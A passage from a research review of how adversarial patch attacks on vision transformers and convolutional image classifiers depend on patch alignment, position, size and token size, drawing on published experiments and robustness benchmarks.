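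Unaligned patches succeeded slightly more often than aligned ones against the ordinary XCiT-small. The last column implies that the attack succeeded on 26 images only with an unaligned patch and on 8 only with an aligned one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The geometry also suggests an advantage for unaligned patches with a convolutional stem like XCiT's, where a patch centred on a crossing covers the most influential part of one token's region. But XCiT also replaces ordinary attention, so this comparison doesn't show that the stem is responsible.

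The adversarially trained models followed no clear trend. Unaligned patches were 2.2 points more effective against DeiT-small, aligned patches were 2.1 points more effective against ResNet-50, and alignment made almost no difference for XCiT-small. The loss maps also showed a strong advantage for aligned positions against the ordinary DeiT-small, but not against the adversarially trained version.

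ResNet-50 is a useful control because it doesn't divide the image into tokens. Its 2.1-point gap probably reflects other differences between the two sets of positions. The aligned set has 27 more positions and reaches the edges of the image, while unaligned patches are always at least 8 pixels from the edges. Gaps of about two points in the other rows could have similar causes, so they are weak evidence about alignment.

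### How the strength of the attack changes the answer

Gu and colleagues found that alignment matters for a newly optimised patch, while Croce and Hein found no effect of alignment on DeiT-small's accuracy. These results are compatible because the attacks differ greatly in strength.

Suppose a strong attack on one image raises the margin loss to 10 with an aligned patch and to 3 with an unaligned one, so both patches fool the model. If a weaker attack reaches 5 less in each case, the losses are 5 and −2, and only the aligned patch succeeds. Alignment adds 7 to the loss under both attacks, but it affects the measured accuracy only when the attack is weak enough to fail sometimes.

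Results for DeiT-B, the larger version of DeiT-small, show how much the choice of attack can matter. Lovisotto and colleagues always put an aligned 16×16 patch in the top left corner and attacked the same 1,000 images with several methods:

- Random search, which uses no gradients, left a robust accuracy of 57.3%.
- Gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 36.0%.
- Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, reduced it to 16.8%.
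- Adding a loss that draws the class token's attention to the patch reduced it to 13.1%.

The attack by Croce and Hein then brought it down to 0% at the same corner. The patch was aligned in every case, so alignment can't explain the fall from 13.1% to 0%. That fall is about as large as the 13.6-point drop in attack success that Gu and colleagues measured when they placed the patch at random. The two figures come from different models and measure success differently, but the comparison shows that a better optimiser can change a result by as much as alignment appeared to. The gap that Gu and colleagues measured might shrink if a stronger attack were used to optimise both the aligned and the randomly placed patches.

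Searching over positions strengthens the attack, because the patch needs to work at only one of the 169 unaligned positions. If a patch had a 10% chance of success at each of the 34 unaligned positions that receive the full optimisation, and these chances were independent, only about 3% of images would survive. The chances are not independent for positions on the same image, but the calculation shows how a patch that usually fails at any one position can still drive robust accuracy close to zero.

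Neither paper tested a strong attack with the patch fixed at a single unaligned position, the set-up closest to a real attacker who knows where the patch will be but can't choose the spot. Until someone tests this, the safest reading is that misalignment makes an ordinary DeiT somewhat harder to attack, by an amount that depends on the attack, and gives no protection against an attacker who can search for a good position.

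Attack strength also affects comparisons between architectures. Croce and Hein note that Patch-Fool, an earlier attack mostly using aligned patches, left robust accuracies of 6.25% on DeiT-small and 24.00% on ResNet-50. Their attack left 0.0% and 1.2%, although on a different set of images. ResNet's apparent advantage shrank from almost 18 points to about one.

### Where in the image the patch sits

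Moving a patch changes both its position in the image and its alignment with the token grid. If a network is more vulnerable in the middle of the image than at the edges, comparing patches at different positions may make that difference look like an effect of the grid.

Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate at each of the 196 aligned positions. They describe the rates on DeiT as similar everywhere and the higher rates on ResNet as clustered in the centre. The supplement to the conference version of their paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, lists these rates. On ResNet-50, they average 42% over the four central positions and 15% over the four corners. On DeiT-small, they average 73% in the centre and 66% in the corners.

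DeiT's vulnerable positions are less concentrated in the middle of the image than ResNet-50's, but "similar" overstates how even its rates are. They range from 42% to 78%, a spread of 36 points, compared with 39 points for ResNet-50 (9% to 48%). Some of that spread is noise, since each position's rate appears to be based on about 100 images, which gives a random error of about five points.

ImageNet photographs usually show the main object near the centre, which could make central patches more effective. To test this, Gu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on images whose main object was in a corner. Central positions were still more vulnerable, with an average rate of 56% against 40% in the corners. For DeiT-tiny, attacked on images with central objects, the rates were 78% in the centre and 74% in the corners. Gu and colleagues concluded that the pattern comes from ResNet's architecture and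 suggested that central pixels reach more of its internal units than edge pixels do.

Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast by repeating their corner attack in the centre of the image. Both positions were aligned with the token grid, so only the location changed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-50, corner | ResNet-50, centre | DeiT-B, corner | DeiT-B, centre |
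|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.1 | 41.5 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| Cross-entropy with momentum | 49.0 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| The same, plus the loss on the class token's attention | – | – | 13.1 | 11.7 |

ResNet-50 lost about 18 points of robust accuracy when the momentum attack's patch moved to the centre. DeiT-B changed by only 1.4 points under the strongest attack, and ViT-B's robust accuracy was close to zero in both places. With the plain cross-entropy attack, however, DeiT-B was 8.2 points more robust at the centre. The finding that transformers' robustness varies little with patch position therefore depends partly on using an attack that works well at every position.

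Patch position also changes how the two architectures compare. Under the momentum attack, ResNet-50 was ahead of DeiT-B by 32 points with the patch in the corner, but by only 10 with it in the centre. A benchmark that always places its patch in a corner makes convolutional networks look much safer than they would be against an attacker who can choose the position.

Adversarial training also affects which patch positions raise the loss most. In all three adversarially trained architectures, Croce and Hein found the highest losses where the patch covered features typical of the object's class, a pattern absent from the ordinary models. A transformer's relatively low sensitivity to patch position may therefore not carry over to its adversarially trained version.

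More recent work also suggests that location can matter a great deal. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved ready-made patches across ImageNet images in steps of two pixels. One 50×50 patch fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches on photographs of traffic signs, against models including ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. Patches placed over the regions that most influenced the classifier succeeded more often than randomly placed ones, and the paper concludes that vision transformers are sensitive to patch location. This conclusion conflicts with the fairly even results for DeiT, although the images, models and attacks all differ.

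### Evidence from newer transformers

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the displacement test, or the comparison of aligned and unaligned patches, on newer transformers. The measurements date from 2021 and 2022 and cover a few ImageNet classifiers, all with 224-pixel inputs.

Token borders still affect how current models process images. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models miscount the squares in a coloured grid when the squares line up with the tokens, and *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports related effects in the image encoders of such models. Neither paper tested adversarial patches. Their results make it plausible that a finished patch would still be sensitive to small shifts on these models, but give little evidence of how well an attacker could optimise a new patch that is not aligned with the token grid.

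The method of Kimhi and colleagues could settle part of this question. Moving the patch in steps of two pixels samples 64 of its 256 possible offsets from a 16-pixel token grid, so a map of attack success on ViT would show directly whether success varies with alignment. Their first release covers only ResNet-50, but they plan to add ViT and ConvNeXt in a later one.

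## Experiments that vary patch size and token size

An experiment can vary the size of the attacker's patch and the size of the model's tokens independently. Nearly all published experiments vary only the patch, because changing the token size usually means training another model. Their results still provide evidence about the role of tokens, because a patch narrower than 16 pixels cannot fill one of ViT's 16×16-pixel tokens. If control of a whole token matters, the damage should grow faster as the patch approaches 16 pixels than the extra area alone would explain.

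### The token attack

Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, varied the attacked area on 10,000 ImageNet images, using ready-made models. Their paper extends *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, which used 300 images. The attack chooses its targets before it changes any pixels:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping blocks of p×p pixels.
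2. Compute the gradient of the loss L on the original image, and score each block b by the size of its gradient: S(b) = √( Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² ), where i runs over the pixels in the block.
3. Keep the K blocks with the highest scores.
4. Move the pixels in those blocks along the gradient repeatedly, until the model gives a wrong answer or the attack reaches its limit of 100 steps.

The score measures how strongly a tiny change to a block would affect the loss, but a large change might do more damage in another block. When K is greater than 1, the attacker can change several small regions in different parts of the image instead of a single patch.

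The attack is fairly weak. With one 16×16 block, it left ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 38.3%, whereas Croce and Hein's search left it with 1.2% on a different set of images. The results are therefore more useful for comparing block sizes than for judging any one model's robustness.

### Five blocks of increasing size

In the main size experiment, the attacker gets five blocks, and only their side length changes. DeiT3 is a later version of DeiT with a revised training recipe, and ConvNeXtV2 is the successor to ConvNeXt. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

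| Model | First tokens (pixels) | No attack | Side 1 (5 pixels in all) | Side 4 (80) | Side 8 (320) | Side 16 (1,280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| DeiT3-Base | 16 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 64.9 | 25.4 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.1 | 74.5 | 46.9 | 22.9 | 4.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 4 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 20.1 |
| Swin-Base | 4 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 65.1 | 34.5 |

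DeiT3-Base does slightly better than ResNet-50 when the blocks are 8 pixels wide and clearly worse when they are 16 pixels wide. Joshi and colleagues again conclude that the size of the blocks relative to the tokens matters.

Doubling a block's side quadruples the attacked area, so a steep fall at 16 pixels may have nothing to do with tokens. ViT loses 17 points between sides 4 and 8 and 41 between sides 8 and 16. Swin-Base's losses grow by almost the same factor, from 13 points to 31, although its first tokens are only 4 pixels wide. Swin-Base also loses just 7 points to five blocks of side 4, even though blocks of that size fill whole tokens in its first layer.

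DeiT3-Base also falls behind ResNet-50 when the attacker controls whole tokens throughout. With blocks fixed at 16×16, DeiT3-Base has a robust accuracy of 44.9% against one block, 11.9% against two and 0.2% against five, compared with 38.3%, 20.8% and 4.7% for ResNet-50. DeiT3-Base's accuracy falls faster as blocks are added, even though the attacker never moves from partial to full control of a token.

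Gu and colleagues found a similarly steep increase in DeiT-small's fooling rate. Attacking two tokens instead of one raised it from 61.5% to 95.4%, compared with an increase from 30.6% to 59.3% on ResNet-50.

A better test of the threshold idea holds the area roughly constant and changes only how the attacker's pixels are arranged. The results of Joshi and colleagues, again in robust accuracy, approximate this comparison.

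| Model | 256 separate pixels | Five 8×8 blocks (320 pixels) | One 16×16 block (256 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 25.4 | 51.1 | 59.5 |
| DeiT3-Base | 12.5 | 25.4 | 44.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 38.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 44.8 | 52.7 | 64.5 |
| Swin-Base | 48.7 | 65.1 | 73.1 |

Filling one token is the least effective arrangement against all five models, including the two with 16-pixel tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the five smaller blocks have 25% more pixels in total and the attacker can put them in the five highest-scoring places. Four of the blocks could also land in the same token and fill it. Still, if full control of a token gave the attacker a large advantage, the arrangements should not have the same order of effectiveness against ViT and DeiT3-Base as against ResNet-50.

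### Shrinking one patch inside a token

Lovisotto and colleagues varied the size of a single patch, which avoids the problem of multiple locations. They kept the patch in the top left corner of the image, so it stayed inside the same 16-pixel token. They used the loss that draws the class token's attention to the patch. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the tiny (T) and base (B) versions of each model.

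| Patch side (pixels) | Share of the token | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 14 | 77% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 24.2 |
| 12 | 56% | 0.0 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 39% | 5.9 | 22.3 | 38.0 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 25% | 34.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 65.3 |
| No patch | – | 73.6 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 |

DeiT-B's results are the most informative because the other three models start at or near zero accuracy, which could hide a threshold. DeiT-B's accuracy rises by 11, 15, 14 and 13 points as the patch shrinks. The smallest gain comes when the patch first stops filling the token, even though that step removes the most pixels. The attacker also doesn't need to cover the whole token, since a 12-pixel patch, which covers 56% of it, still fools ViT-T on every image.

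A gradual change does not rule out an attack that works through attention. Suppose the score in the earlier simplified attention calculation is 8 when the attacker controls the whole token, and falls in proportion to the share controlled. The five patch sizes then receive 94%, 70%, 32%, 10% and 4% of the attention, a large drop but without a jump at the token border. The sweep is therefore evidence against a special effect of covering the last few pixels of a token, but it can't show whether smaller patches fail because they attract less attention or because they control fewer pixels.

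The sweep also stops at 16 pixels and includes no convolutional network. Patches of 18 or 20 pixels would show whether growth slows once the patch fills its token and extends into the next. Running the same sizes on a ResNet would show how much of the growth comes from patch area alone.

### Changing only some of a token's pixels

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separated the number of attacked pixels from the number of attacked tokens. Its basic attack picks the token that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and queries. It then optimises that token's pixels for 250 steps, using cross-entropy plus a term that rewards attention to the attacked token. For ResNets, the attack uses gradients to choose the region.

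The sparse variant may change only k pixels, so it must also learn which ones to change. It gives every candidate pixel a continuous score, changes the k pixels with the highest scores, and updates all the scores after each step. Selecting the top k has no useful gradient, so the update treats the selection as if it were smooth.

With one attacked token, the robust accuracy of DeiT-small and ResNet-50 (in percent, on 2,500 images) changed as follows:

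| Share of the image changed | Approximate share of the token | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| 0.3% | 59% | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.4% | 78% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 7.9 | 24.0 |

Of the two models, DeiT-small is more robust when the attacker changes a fifth of the token but less robust at three-fifths. Fu and colleagues conclude that the density of changed pixels within a token helps determine which architecture does better. The table supports that conclusion, but the ranking reverses well before the attacker controls the whole token, and DeiT-small's accuracy does not fall faster as the changed share nears 100%.

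The same reversal appears when the attacker can change every pixel in the token, but only by a limited amount, so it does not depend on density alone. With a limit of 8/255 for each colour value, DeiT-small kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. With a limit of 128/255, they kept 14.5% and 24.6%. The attacker had access to the whole token in both cases, so DeiT-small seems to be more sensitive than ResNet-50 to the total amount of change within a token, however the attacker achieves it.

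Fu and colleagues also fixed the number of changed pixels at 0.5% of the image, almost exactly the area of one token, and let the attacker spread them over more tokens.

| Tokens the attacker may use | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| All 196 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Of these options, packing the pixels into a single token produces the weakest attack on both models. Spreading them out strengthens the attack on ResNet-50 far more than the attack on DeiT-small, so a benchmark that uses only token-sized patches will favour ResNet-50.

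The rise in DeiT-small's accuracy from 1.4% to 3.6% must come from an imperfect optimiser. A perfect attack could never do worse with all 196 tokens than with 16, because it could still choose the same pixels. Differences of two or three points in this table are too small to interpret. Scattered pixels are much harder to place on a real object than a sticker, so the experiment helps explain how the models respond but does not measure a practical patch attack.

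### What changes when the tokens get smaller

All of these experiments used a fixed set of models. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs with 16-pixel and 32-pixel tokens, but did not test adversarial patches. The effect of token size depended on the type of disturbance:

- **Natural corruptions.** Smaller tokens improved accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, provided that the models had been through large-scale pretraining. Smaller tokens also mean more computation, which may account for part of the gain.
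- **Shifts and rotations.** For each image, the attacker tried 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, and needed only one to cause an error. ViTs with 16-pixel tokens held up about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel tokens lost much more accuracy.
- **Conflicting shape and texture.** On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, models with 32-pixel tokens chose the shape more often. Smaller tokens made the models rely more on texture.

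These results support conflicting predictions about patches. Models with smaller tokens tolerate corruptions and shifts better, which suggests that they might also resist patches better, but they rely more on texture, which might make them easier to fool with a small, strongly textured region.

Tests with norm-bounded attacks also don't clearly show which token size is more robust. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked ViT-B with both token sizes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The version with 16-pixel tokens was slightly more accurate under two attacks (39.5% against 37.9%, and 20.3% against 17.6%) and slightly less accurate under two others (0.0% against 1.8%, and 0.3% against 4.4%). Two further attacks reduced the accuracy of both versions to zero.

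### Why higher resolution is not a test of token size

Published models often come in 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions, both with 16-pixel tokens. The larger input has 576 tokens instead of 196, so each token covers a smaller part of the scene. Experimenters can compare the two versions to study smaller tokens, but the result depends on how they scale the patch.

When Lovisotto and colleagues tested higher-resolution images, they kept the patch at 16×16 pixels, so it still filled one token but covered 0.17% of the image instead of 0.51%. The higher resolution appeared to help, as robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 1.9% on ViT-B and from 13.1% to 40.6% on DeiT-B.

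*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* instead gave the attacker three blocks at 384 pixels and one at 224 pixels, which kept the attacked share of the image almost constant. The higher resolution now appeared to make ViT less robust, with robust accuracy falling from 13.6% at 224 pixels to 1.3% at 384 pixels. The two papers used different attacks, and three separate blocks are not equivalent to one larger patch, so neither result isolates the effect of token size.

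A fairer comparison would enlarge the patch along with the image, to about 27×27 pixels for a 384-pixel input. But this patch would no longer match the token grid, and the two model versions would still differ in training and in how much detail they receive. For convolutional networks, input size alone may matter little. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with inputs of 32, 48 and 64 pixels and found only a minor effect on the fooling rate.

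### Why 14-pixel models do not settle the question

Some published tables include models with 14-pixel tokens, but these are usually the largest models in their families, so comparing them with models that have 16-pixel tokens doesn't isolate the effect of token size. Against a single 16×16 block, Joshi and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 21.9% for DeiT3-Huge, which has 14-pixel tokens, and 55.3% for DeiT3-Large, which has 16-pixel tokens. In CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to captions, the version with smaller tokens was slightly more robust. Its robust accuracy was 3.6% for the large version with 14-pixel tokens and 1.5% for the base version with 16-pixel tokens.

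The attack is also not equivalent for the two token sizes. Joshi and colleagues used 16-pixel blocks throughout, which line up with 16-pixel tokens but mostly straddle 14-pixel ones. If the grid of blocks starts in the corner of the image, only 16 of the 196 blocks contain a whole 14-pixel token.

Training can affect vulnerability more than a two-pixel difference in token size plausibly could. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a test of realistic patches, measured attack success rates of 66% and 40% on two ViT-B models that both have 16-pixel tokens but differ in their training data. Across all the transformers tested, the rates ranged from 40% to over 99%.

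### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same transformer with several token sizes and attacked each version with adversarial patches. Recent work on small tokens measures accuracy and the amount of computation instead. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) tests an alternative to attention that needs less computation, with tokens as small as 2 pixels. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) studies one-pixel tokens for estimating the height of forest canopies.

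Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, come closest to providing the necessary models. They trained DeiT-Base on 128-pixel images with tokens of 16, 8, 4 and 2 pixels, and clean accuracy was 78.1%, 81.0%, 82.3% and 82.9% respectively. To separate the effect of token size from that of token number, they also stretched the grid of 16-pixel tokens to 1,024 tokens by interpolation. Accuracy was only 78.2%, compared with 82.3% for the same number of real 4-pixel tokens, so the gain came from finer detail rather than a longer sequence.

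A controlled patch experiment could follow the same plan. The experimenter would train one architecture with tokens of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, using the same data, recipe and image size, and repeat each training run to measure random variation. They would then test each model on patches from about 6 to 40 pixels wide, with closely spaced sizes around 8, 16 and 32. If filling a token matters, robust accuracy should start to fall more steeply at larger patch sizes in models with larger tokens. If only area matters, the curves of robust accuracy against patch size should have the same shape in all three models.

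Smaller tokens raise clean accuracy, so the fairest score is the fooling rate on images that every model classifies correctly. The experimenter should optimise patches separately for positions aligned with the token grid and positions displaced from it, and continue until more steps or a different loss no longer change the result. Otherwise, a model with 784 tokens might look safer than one with 49 only because the same attack takes longer to succeed.

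Stretched tokens, as used by Wang and colleagues, would be a useful control for the number of tokens. But interpolation mixes neighbouring tokens, so a patch would affect several of them at once, much as it does with a convolutional stem.

Training time is manageable except with the smallest tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that one pass through ImageNet at 224 pixels takes DeiT-Base 0.36 hours on an A100 graphics processor with 16-pixel tokens, 1.86 hours with 8-pixel tokens and 9.79 hours with 4-pixel tokens. Their 300-pass recipe would take about 110, 560 and 2,900 hours, respectively.

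*FlexiViT* (2022) is a ViT that works with many token sizes after a single training run, so a first test would not require training a separate model for each size. Only the map from pixels to tokens and the position vectors change with token size, while the attention layers keep the same weights. An experiment could therefore test the same adversarial patch sizes on one network at several token sizes. Training for many token sizes might change how the network responds to adversarial patches, so the result would still need to be confirmed on separately trained models.

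## Comparisons of published models and large robustness benchmarks

Researchers often compare architectures by downloading trained models and attacking them. This takes little enough compute to cover dozens of designs, including Swin and ConvNeXt, which the experiments on patch position left out. But uncontrolled differences between released models make it hard to attribute a gap in robustness to any single component.

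### From one attacked token to twenty

Joshi and colleagues ran their token attack, which selects a chosen number of 16×16 blocks by gradient size and replaces them, on 28 released models. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for 16 of the models. BEiT and BEiTv2 have 16-pixel tokens and global attention like ViT, but they learn to predict hidden parts of images before they learn to classify.

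| Model | No attack | 1 block | 5 blocks | 10 blocks | 20 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Large | 86.2 | 73.4 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Swin-Base | 85.1 | 73.1 | 34.5 | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| Swin (size not given) | 82.9 | 69.1 | 30.7 | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| BEiT-Large | 87.3 | 67.6 | 24.8 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Large | 86.9 | 65.5 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 2.19 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 86.7 | 64.5 | 20.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 |
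| ViT | 85.0 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| DeiT3-Large | 84.6 | 55.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-101-D | 82.1 | 54.5 | 19.3 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| BEiT-Base | 84.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| BEiTv2-Base | 86.3 | 52.1 | 17.7 | 7.1 | 1.61 |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.6 | 44.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 38.3 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| DeiT3-Small | 81.5 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
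| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

With one block, the three Swin models rank highest, and differences in clean accuracy don't explain their lead. The attack fools Swin-Base on about 14% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, compared with 26% for ConvNeXtV2-Base, 30% for ViT and 52% for ResNet-50. With 10,000 test images, the random error in each score is at most about half a percentage point.

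The models' ranking changes as the attacker gets more blocks. DeiT3-Large and ResNet-101-D are less than a percentage point apart with one block, but with five, DeiT3-Large scores 0.3% and ResNet-101-D scores 19.3%. ViT also falls behind ResNet-101-D. Swin-Base still leads at five blocks, but ConvNeXtV2-Large overtakes it at ten. With 20 blocks, which cover about 10% of the image, ConvNeXtV2-Large classifies 219 of the 10,000 images correctly and Swin-Base classifies 6.

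The one-block column is the closest to an ordinary patch attack, since the later columns have several small patches in different places. Swin's steep fall would make sense if windows help mainly by confining a disturbance, because twenty scattered blocks can disturb most of the 64 first-stage windows at once. The table isn't enough to test this explanation, because Swin differs from the other models in too many ways.

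Swin and ConvNeXtV2 both have non-overlapping patchify stems, so their high scores aren't evidence that overlapping first layers improve robustness. Joshi and colleagues attribute the scores to overlapping tokens, but Swin's shift changes only which tokens share a window. They also retrained Swin with different shifts, and that experiment is relevant to the effect of windowed attention.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the token grid

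Training data is probably the largest uncontrolled difference. Joshi and colleagues don't list the data used to train each model, but clean accuracy can suggest what it was. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured 75.8% for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone and 84.6% for one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. The ViT in the token attack reached 85.0%, so it had probably also been pretrained extensively. The corresponding figures for Swin-B are 83.4% and 85.1%, and the Swin-Base that Joshi and colleagues attacked scored 85.1%.

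CLIP shows how much training can matter. Its ResNet-50 kept 6.6% accuracy against one block, while the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 38.3%. These two networks aren't identical, but they are far more alike than ResNet-50 and ViT, whose accuracies differ by only 21 points. CLIP also classifies differently, by comparing an image with written descriptions of the classes. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet kept 37.1%. CLIP's ViT-B/16 kept 1.5%, which its 16-pixel tokens and global attention can't explain, because the ordinary ViT-B/16 has both.

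Joshi and colleagues suggest that masked pretraining, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of an image, makes BEiT less dependent on any one token. The one-block scores don't clearly support this, since BEiT-Base is 10 points ahead of DeiT3-Base but 5 points behind ViT. An advantage does appear with ten blocks, where BEiTv2-Base keeps 7.1% and ViT keeps 0.7%. ConvNeXtV2 also uses masked pretraining, so its results combine the effects of that pretraining and of convolution.

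Model size also affects accuracy, though not in a consistent direction. DeiT3's one-block accuracy is 21.3% for the small version, 46.6% for the medium, 44.9% for the base and 55.3% for the large. This 34-point range is more than twice the gap between Swin-Base and ViT. BEiT gains 13 points between its base and large versions, while Swin-Large is no better than Swin-Base.

The attack is also fairly weak, which may favour some architectures. Joshi and colleagues write that they searched for the best attack settings for each model, but their supplement lists one step size and a limit of 100 steps for every experiment. If all the models got the same settings, some of the gaps may reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each network.

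Choosing blocks by their gradients can also strengthen or weaken an attack relative to random choice, depending on the model. Fu and colleagues compared ways of choosing the attacked token, using only the classification loss. DeiT-small kept 11.7% accuracy with gradient-based selection, 7.4% with random selection and 6.3% with attention-based selection, so the gradient-based attack was the weakest of the three. On ResNet-50, gradient-based selection was stronger than random selection, leaving 24.0% accuracy instead of 31.6%. A benchmark that picks locations by gradient can therefore make a transformer look several points safer relative to a ResNet than one that picks them at random. Nobody appears to have made this comparison on Swin or ConvNeXtV2.

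### Two doubtful entries in the token-attack results

The table above omits ConvNeXtV2-Huge because its two published scores conflict. The main paper reports 73.3% against one 16×16 block, level with the best Swin models. The supplement reports 61.8% for what it describes as the same attack, which is below ConvNeXtV2-Base. The other models' scores are the same in both places, and the 11.5-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

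Input size may explain the discrepancy. Joshi and colleagues say they attacked this model with a 24×24 block to compensate for its larger input. That block covers the same share of a 336-pixel image as a 16×16 block does of a 224-pixel one. If the two scores come from different block sizes, the higher score would come from the smaller block, which is the weaker attack. But both tables label the block as 16×16, so readers can't tell which score is comparable with the rest.

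The second problem is that the paper may cite the wrong source for three models labelled "ConvViT", which kept only 26.4%, 10.6% and 4.0% against one block. The clean accuracies of the tiny, small and base versions (73.5%, 81.3% and 82.2%) resemble those of ConViT, which cuts the image into separate squares, as ViT does, and builds a preference for nearby tokens into its attention. The paper instead cites CvT, a transformer that forms its tokens with overlapping convolutions. If the models are ConViT, their low scores are not evidence that a convolutional stem makes a model very fragile.

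The paper also states that all its vision transformers except Swin use non-overlapping tokens, which fits ConViT but not CvT. The identification as ConViT is still an inference, so these scores shouldn't count as evidence for or against convolutional stems.

### What the broad benchmarks measure

Three larger projects compare many of the same architectures, but none of them includes adversarial patches.

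| Benchmark | Models | Control over training | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustART | 49 architectures, including ResNet, ViT, DeiT and Swin but not ConvNeXt | Same schedule and image augmentation, but two optimisers | Nine norm-bounded attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1), each at three strengths |
| ARES-Bench | 55 models, including ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, XCiT and Swin | Mostly released models, plus new adversarial training of four architectures | Eight norm-bounded attacks (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) |
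| RobustBench | Models submitted by many research groups | None | Norm-bounded attacks (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) |

All three also test natural disturbances such as noise and blur, and use AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that does not need to be tuned for each model.

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) is the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. It trained each architecture for up to 100 passes through ImageNet with the same augmentation. Transformers used a different optimiser from convolutional networks because they can fail to train with the same one. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B with 32-pixel tokens was the second most robust model, followed by DeiT-B in third place and ViT-B with 16-pixel tokens in fourth. Swin was not in the top five. Tang and colleagues found that Swin behaved more like a convolutional network, resisting natural disturbances better than ViT but attacks less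 well. They suggest that its windows and shrinking grids are responsible, but didn't test either separately.

Using one training recipe for every model removes one source of confusion from the comparison but doesn't treat the architectures equally. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe and 75.1% with one designed for transformers. The transformer recipe also lowered its score against the worst case of all the weakest attacks from 22.3% to 18.7%. A shared recipe may therefore test a version of an architecture that nobody would deploy.

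Liu and colleagues' **ARES-Bench** covers newer designs and plots accuracy over a range of attack strengths. Among ordinarily trained models, ViT resisted large perturbations best, while the accuracy of Swin-B and the large XCiT fell quickly. The order was different after adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

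| Size | Swin | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55.6 | 54.3 | 43.7 |
| Base | 57.3 | 56.8 | 49.7 |
| Large | 62.3 | 60.1 | – |

The base versions are the fairest to compare because all three have 83 or 84 million parameters, whereas the small ViT is less than half the size of the small Swin. Each score comes from 1,000 images and has a random error of about 1.6 points, so Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are effectively tied, but both are clearly ahead of ViT-B.

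Liu and colleagues explain these results in two ways. In their introduction, they credit Swin's attention and its hierarchy of grids. Later, because ConvNeXt does almost as well without attention, they point to features such as patchified input, larger filters and fewer normalisation layers. Patchified input can't explain the lead over ViT, because ViT has it too. Training could account for a gap of this size, since a combination of data augmentation and other standard techniques raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% without changing the architecture.

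The effect of pretraining also varies by architecture and by study. In ARES-Bench, pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ordinary ViTs more robust to attacks and Swin less robust. Tang and colleagues found that it lowered worst-case robustness in both ViTs and convolutional networks.

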